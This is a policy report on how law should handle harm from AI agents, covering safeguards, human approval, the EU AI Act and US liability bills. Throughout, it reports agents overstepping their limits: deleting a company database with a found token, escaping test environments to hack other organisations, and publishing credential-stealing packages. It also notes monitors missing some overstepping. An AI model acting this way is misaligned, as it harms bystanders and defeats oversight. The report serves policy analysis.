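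Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers can't sue over negligent treatment but their families can. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, without measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do for fear of lawsuits may therefore be waste. A company afraid of lawsuits over its agent might similarly require so many approvals that staff stop reading the requests.

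Who pays can matter as much as how much they pay. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) studied American births between 1989 and 2001. Complications rose after states capped damages for pain, but fell after states limited the rule that lets a patient collect everything from the richest defendant, possibly because doctors could no longer rely on the hospital to pay their share. A deployer might also be less careful if it expected a large AI developer to pay for the deployer's mistakes.

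Doctors are an imperfect comparison because most have insurance, and their premiums often depend little on their own record. Polluting companies are closer to the flood pump example. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) found that the affected subsidiaries' plants then increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent compared with similar plants. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution controls rather than higher production. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

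In the early 2000s, Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds in advance, which the state could use if they failed to clean up. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that roughly one producer in 20 left the industry almost at once and that pollution problems fell sharply. The producers that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records.

A similar requirement for AI agents could drive out careless companies, but setting it too high would also exclude some worthwhile ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out businesses just because they have few assets. With the safeguard, the flood pump agent causes only $2 million of harm on average. A company could easily pay for that but be unable to post a $1 billion bond.

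## What should be required before an agent acts, and what do laws require now?

The most useful safeguards limit what an AI agent can do by default and require human approval only for the few acts that nobody can undo. Laws require little of this so far. The EU has postponed its main human oversight requirement until at least December 2027, and by early December 2026 the US Congress had passed none of the main bills on harm from agents.

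### Safeguards and the errors they suit

Most safeguards for agents come from ordinary software and accounting, and each suits a different kind of error.

| Safeguard | Example | Error it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A booking agent can read customer records but can't delete them | Damage outside the agent's task | Someone has to work out what the task needs |
| Spending limit | An agent can spend $500 a day | Repeated or oversized payments | It does nothing about leaks or injuries |
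| Waiting period | A deletion takes effect after 48 hours | Mistakes that someone will soon notice | It doesn't suit urgent acts |
| Human approval | A nurse confirms before an agent sends a medical file | Rare acts that nobody can undo | People may approve without reading |
| Staged release | An agent works in one shop for a month before it works in 40 | Faults that show up in ordinary use | Rare faults may not appear in time |
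| Licensing | A regulator tests a driverless car before it carries passengers | Severe harm to strangers | It is slow and needs expert officials |

Narrow permissions are usually the best place to start, because they work even if nobody predicted the mistake. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had been limited to managing web addresses, as the company's founder believed it was, the attempt to delete the database would have failed with an error message. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to list the tools, credentials and network access their agents have, and to give each agent only the access its work requires.

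A spending limit makes the worst case predictable. If an agent can spend $500 a day and someone checks its purchases every three days, it can waste at most $1,500 between checks. Liability also works better when the maximum loss is known, because a business can insure against it or set aside enough money to cover it.

Staged release is less reliable, because an agent that works well in its first setting can still fail in the next. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

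A trial can also be too short. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one job out of every 1,000. A trial of 200 jobs has only an 18 percent chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 jobs, and by then the agent would probably have made the mistake about three times. So a trial is a good way to find only those errors that a business can tolerate.

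Licensing works best when officials know what to test. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up schemes to certify driverless vehicles and their operators, including what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls in effect a driving test. It is much harder to design a test for a general-purpose agent that might do someone's accounts and also answer their patients. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers instead. According to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, a licence would have depended on risk management, testing before release and programmes for reporting incidents. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

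### Do people read what they approve?

People approve most of what agents ask to do. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. The company's study of agent autonomy also found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users.

People may be reading an agent's requests even if they approve almost all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are bad. A reviewer who caught all ten would approve 99 percent of the requests, while one who approved everything without reading would approve 100 percent. The share of bad requests that reviewers catch is more useful than the approval rate, but companies rarely publish it.

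There is still good reason to expect careless approvals. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will stop using their own judgment and rubber-stamp what an AI suggests. A 2024 experiment they cite, by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues, found that people followed advice they believed came from an AI even when it contradicted their own assessment. In medicine, where the evidence goes back further, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were unimportant, and a doctor who dismisses 20 trivial warnings is more likely to dismiss the serious one that follows.

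The obvious remedy is to ask for permission less often. In October 2025 Anthropic said that confining Claude Code to a restricted workspace had cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Software can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic later added a second model to screen Claude Code's actions, and in the company's tests it missed about 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The second model probably does better than a bored person would, but it isn't reliable enough for actions that can't be undone.

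Fewer requests also mean less delay. If an agent took 2,000 actions a week and a person needed 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours. If only 0.8 percent were irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate, reviewing just those 16 would take eight minutes. Identifying them is the hard part, since even researchers who study reversibility often disagree about which actions qualify.

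When an agent needs human approval, waiting for the reviewer may take longer than the review itself. An agent that asks for approval at 6 pm may wait until 9 am for a 30-second decision. Good measurements of this delay are scarce. The tests of Cordon, which checks an agent's whole task at once, used automatic approvals, so they included no wait for a person.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is designed mostly to prevent harm. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before agents were in wide use. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in certain regulated products or in listed fields such as education and the administration of justice.

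Many agents don't clearly belong in either group. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines help a little. Under them, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if such uses are foreseeable.

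Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that supplies it) to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties suit agents badly. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. An agent that acts in unfamiliar situations, or does something irreversible, may not meet those conditions. They are right about fast, one-off errors, since nobody could have pressed a stop button in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. But a stop button would be very useful against an agent that emailed one patient's file to the wrong person every hour.

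They also argue that a provider can meet its duty by telling deployers which oversight measures to set up, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to set them up. On that reading, a hospital could buy an agent with an approval screen and leave the screen switched off. But a court might read the Act more strictly, because deployers do have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and suspend the system if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

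None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the technical standards were late. Even then, most providers will assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't require a regulator's approval before a system goes on sale.

The Act also gives victims no right to sue under it, though they can use other laws. Regulators can fine a company or order it to withdraw a system, but a fine doesn't compensate the victims.

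#### Powers over the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a global turnover of €10 billion could face a €300 million fine, but none of the money would go to a company its agents had hacked.

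The first serious test may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

#### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the Commission. The Act's definition covers events that directly or indirectly lead to:

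- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "irreversible" is too restrictive here. Read literally, it could exclude a two-day power cut caused by an agent, because engineers can restore the supply. But that wouldn't undo the harm from cancelled hospital operations or recover spoiled food. If a patient died, the incident would count under the first heading, but a regulator would want to know about the power cut even if nobody died.

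The Act's reporting rules may also miss purely digital harm. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects in this part of the Act, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines aren't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

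A report may help a victim discover who was responsible, though it doesn't undo the incident or provide compensation. That would have been useful to Hugging Face, which for days didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

#### The liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law on compensation, the AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier to sue someone whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm. If a victim proved the carelessness and showed that it had probably influenced the system's behavior, the court could have presumed that it caused that behavior. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

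The directive would have applied to losses that each country's law already recognised, so it could have helped a job applicant whom an agent rejected because of her race. The EU's new product liability rules mostly leave out such cases. But victims would still have had to prove fault, and the directive would not have required anyone to adopt safeguards.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims not covered by the product rules now depend on each country's ordinary law, including its rules on who must prove what.

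### The US administration's case for liability

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported. David Sacks, the White House's former senior adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

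In October, after Anthropic disclosed the fake murder tip, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Taken literally, the demand goes well beyond what American courts order, since they often refuse to compensate purely financial losses or distress.

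The administration has also argued for limits on liability in a policy framework it published earlier in 2026. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it wants Congress to avoid open-ended liability and doesn't think developers should be responsible when someone else misuses their tools. These positions are compatible if the administration wants developers to pay only for what their own models do unprompted. But a developer could describe many accidents as misuse, for example by blaming a customer for giving an agent too much access.

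Some AI companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September, executives signed a White House document that called for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but a victim would have trouble enforcing a moral obligation in court.

### The main proposals in Congress

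Several members of Congress want to change who pays, and others want the power to stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Losses it covers | Prevents or pays? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Reckless design or use that leads to hacking | Harm from hacking | Pays, and adds criminal penalties | Announced in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | An agent harms a third party | Harm to third parties | Pays | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
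| AI LEAD Act | A defective or badly designed AI system, a missing warning or a broken promise | A wide range, including financial loss | Pays | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | A catastrophe caused by an advanced model | Losses from the catastrophe | Pays | Model text, July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Officials judge an advanced model unsafe | None | Prevents | No public text as of mid-September 2026 |

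The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

#### Hacking by agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold companies liable when their agents hack someone. Roll Call described the test as reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Stanciuc described a developer's duty to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, which victims would find much harder to prove than negligence.

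News reports also differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Roll Call wrote on 1 October that Hawley planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026) wrote the same day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced it.

The bill would help a victim like Hugging Face by making clear that the laws against hacking apply to companies whose agents hack. It would not help the car-rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. That agent made a terrible decision, but it used a working token, so the deletion may not count as hacking.

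#### Harm to third parties

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a broader proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that a developer could be liable even if it took reasonable care.

This would be a large change for bystanders such as the gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list. They have no contract with anyone involved and no way to see how careful the developer was. The rule could also be unfair to developers if it applied regardless of what the deployer did, because a developer can't prevent a business from giving a well-behaved agent the passwords to all its systems.

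#### AI as a product

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for a claim: careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken express promise, and strict liability for a defect that makes a system unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it covers losses that the EU's product rules exclude.

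Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, developers would bear most of the responsibility. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Individuals and federal and state attorneys general could sue. The bill doesn't tell companies what safety steps to take, because its sponsors expect the threat of lawsuits to make developers choose their own. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. This would help people who learn late that an agent was involved.

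Critics think the bill would do more harm than good. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set American AI back. Drug & Device Law Blog objects that the bill's findings seem to allude to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

#### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a bill for legislators to copy. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if a model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

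- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Victims could sue without proving carelessness or a defect, and a developer couldn't use contracts to shift the cost to its customers. Developers that release a model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

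Under the threshold, families would have to prove fault or a defect if an agent's mistake killed 99 people and did no other damage, but not if it killed 100. The Future of Life Institute has a companion bill on defective models that could help in smaller cases. It would direct courts to consider, among other things, how well people could control the model.

Strict liability wouldn't guarantee that a developer could pay for a catastrophe, and the institute's summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance.

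#### Stopping a model before release

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would apply before harm occurs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. In September the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

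The power to control a model's release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the internal model that carried out most of the attack was never meant for release, and that its agents escaped during testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to addressing that problem. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. An order could limit a long attack, but it would come too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

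#### What California already requires

California's SB 53, now in force, requires developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI, three of the four categories require physical harm to have already happened, and one of those applies only to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an agent escaped from a test and attacked another company, the developer would often not have to report it. A state executive order now calls for a new definition that covers such escapes.

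### The case for relying on liability

The best argument for liability is that it doesn't require anyone to predict what agents will do. The AI Act shows how quickly detailed rules can become outdated. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense for software that recognises faces. Gardhouse and colleagues ask what accuracy would mean for an agent that divides up limited housing assistance, where no single answer is correct. A court can look at what the agent did to a particular family and ask whether the people in charge were careless, without having to define accuracy.

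Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this argument to the Senate in September 2026, praising the common law, which judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable". Dean Ball, a policy writer and former adviser to the Trump administration, had already drafted a statute on similar lines. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed strengthening the common law and pausing for three years to learn before states passed precautionary rules.

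Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand agents. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, with work ranging from research policy to enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues put its pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, while leading AI companies' European offices typically pay $241,000 to $422,000. An official who knows less than the developer may forbid something harmless or approve something dangerous.

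Finally, safeguards can remove the reason for having an agent. A clinic might use one to answer patients' questions overnight. If a nurse had to approve every reply, patients would still wait until morning. Under a liability rule, the clinic can let the agent answer simple questions and pay for the occasional mistake.

### The case against it

Liability can't restore what is irreplaceable, and it only weakly deters companies that can't pay or don't expect victims to sue. It also works only if the law makes somebody liable, which American law often doesn't do clearly. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Ohm praised the common law, but he also asked Congress to change it by adopting strict liability for developers.

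Courts are also slow to supply the missing rules. Judges can decide only the disputes that people bring, so someone has to suffer a loss before anyone learns what the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators that courts might respond slowly and leave victims uncompensated. A business might wait years for a decision, as in the CrowdStrike lawsuit, which is still undecided more than two years after the outage.

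Like regulators, the people who build and use AI agents have incomplete knowledge. Reed and colleagues describe how the developer knows a model's weaknesses, the business that adapts it knows what it changed, and the user knows what it is for. None of them knows all three. A small firm that has to pay for an agent's mistake may have lacked the information to prevent it, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make the firm much more careful. Requiring developers to share what they know could do more to prevent such mistakes.

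Some proposals try to combine the two approaches by offering developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept audits and publish safety information. Haykel calls this the "carrot". It could encourage precautions that the threat of liability alone wouldn't, but an injured person couldn't sue an immune developer for compensation.

### Two errors at a letting agency

The two cases are easier to judge with specific mistakes in mind. Suppose a small agency uses an AI agent to manage 300 rented homes. One month the agent collects a tenant's $1,200 rent twice. The agency returns the money within a week, but the tenant's bank has already charged a $35 overdraft fee.

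Liability works well here because the tenant notices the error, the sum is easy to prove, and the agency can afford $35. If a law required a person to spend a minute approving each collection, the agency would pay for five hours of work a month to prevent a loss smaller than those wages. The agency has good reason to add a cheap software check that blocks a second charge for the same rent, and it understands its own billing better than a regulator does.

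Suppose one of the tenants has moved to get away from a violent former partner, and the agent emails her new lease to everyone on her old one, including him. The agency can apologise and pay for another move, and she may have a claim for her fear, but the agency can't make him forget the address. If he attacks her before she can leave, no payment would put her back where she was.

Prevention also takes little time. If the agency sends a tenant's address to another person ten times a month, and a member of staff spends two minutes checking each message, the checks take 20 minutes a month, and ten messages are few enough to read properly. If the agency chooses its own safeguards and nobody there thinks of this danger, the tenant bears the consequences, though an advocate of liability could fairly reply that the agency knows its tenants and should make that choice. A rule that a person must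 check before an agent sends someone's home address to anyone else doesn't depend on the technology, so officials could write it without knowing how the agent works, and it would go out of date slowly.

Few of the laws and proposals above would cover either mistake. An agent that collects rent and sends emails probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the oversight duty wouldn't apply even after 2027. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires the agency to keep addresses secure but lets it decide how. In the US, the bills on hacking and catastrophe wouldn't apply, though the CLAIM Act or the AI LEAD Act might help the woman sue the developer afterwards.

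The closest American proposal to a rule for everyday agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it. It would require companies that supply agents to consumers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, protect users' data, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. The bill is mainly about agents that shop and manage accounts for the people who chose them, whereas the agent that had the woman's address would work for her landlord's agency.
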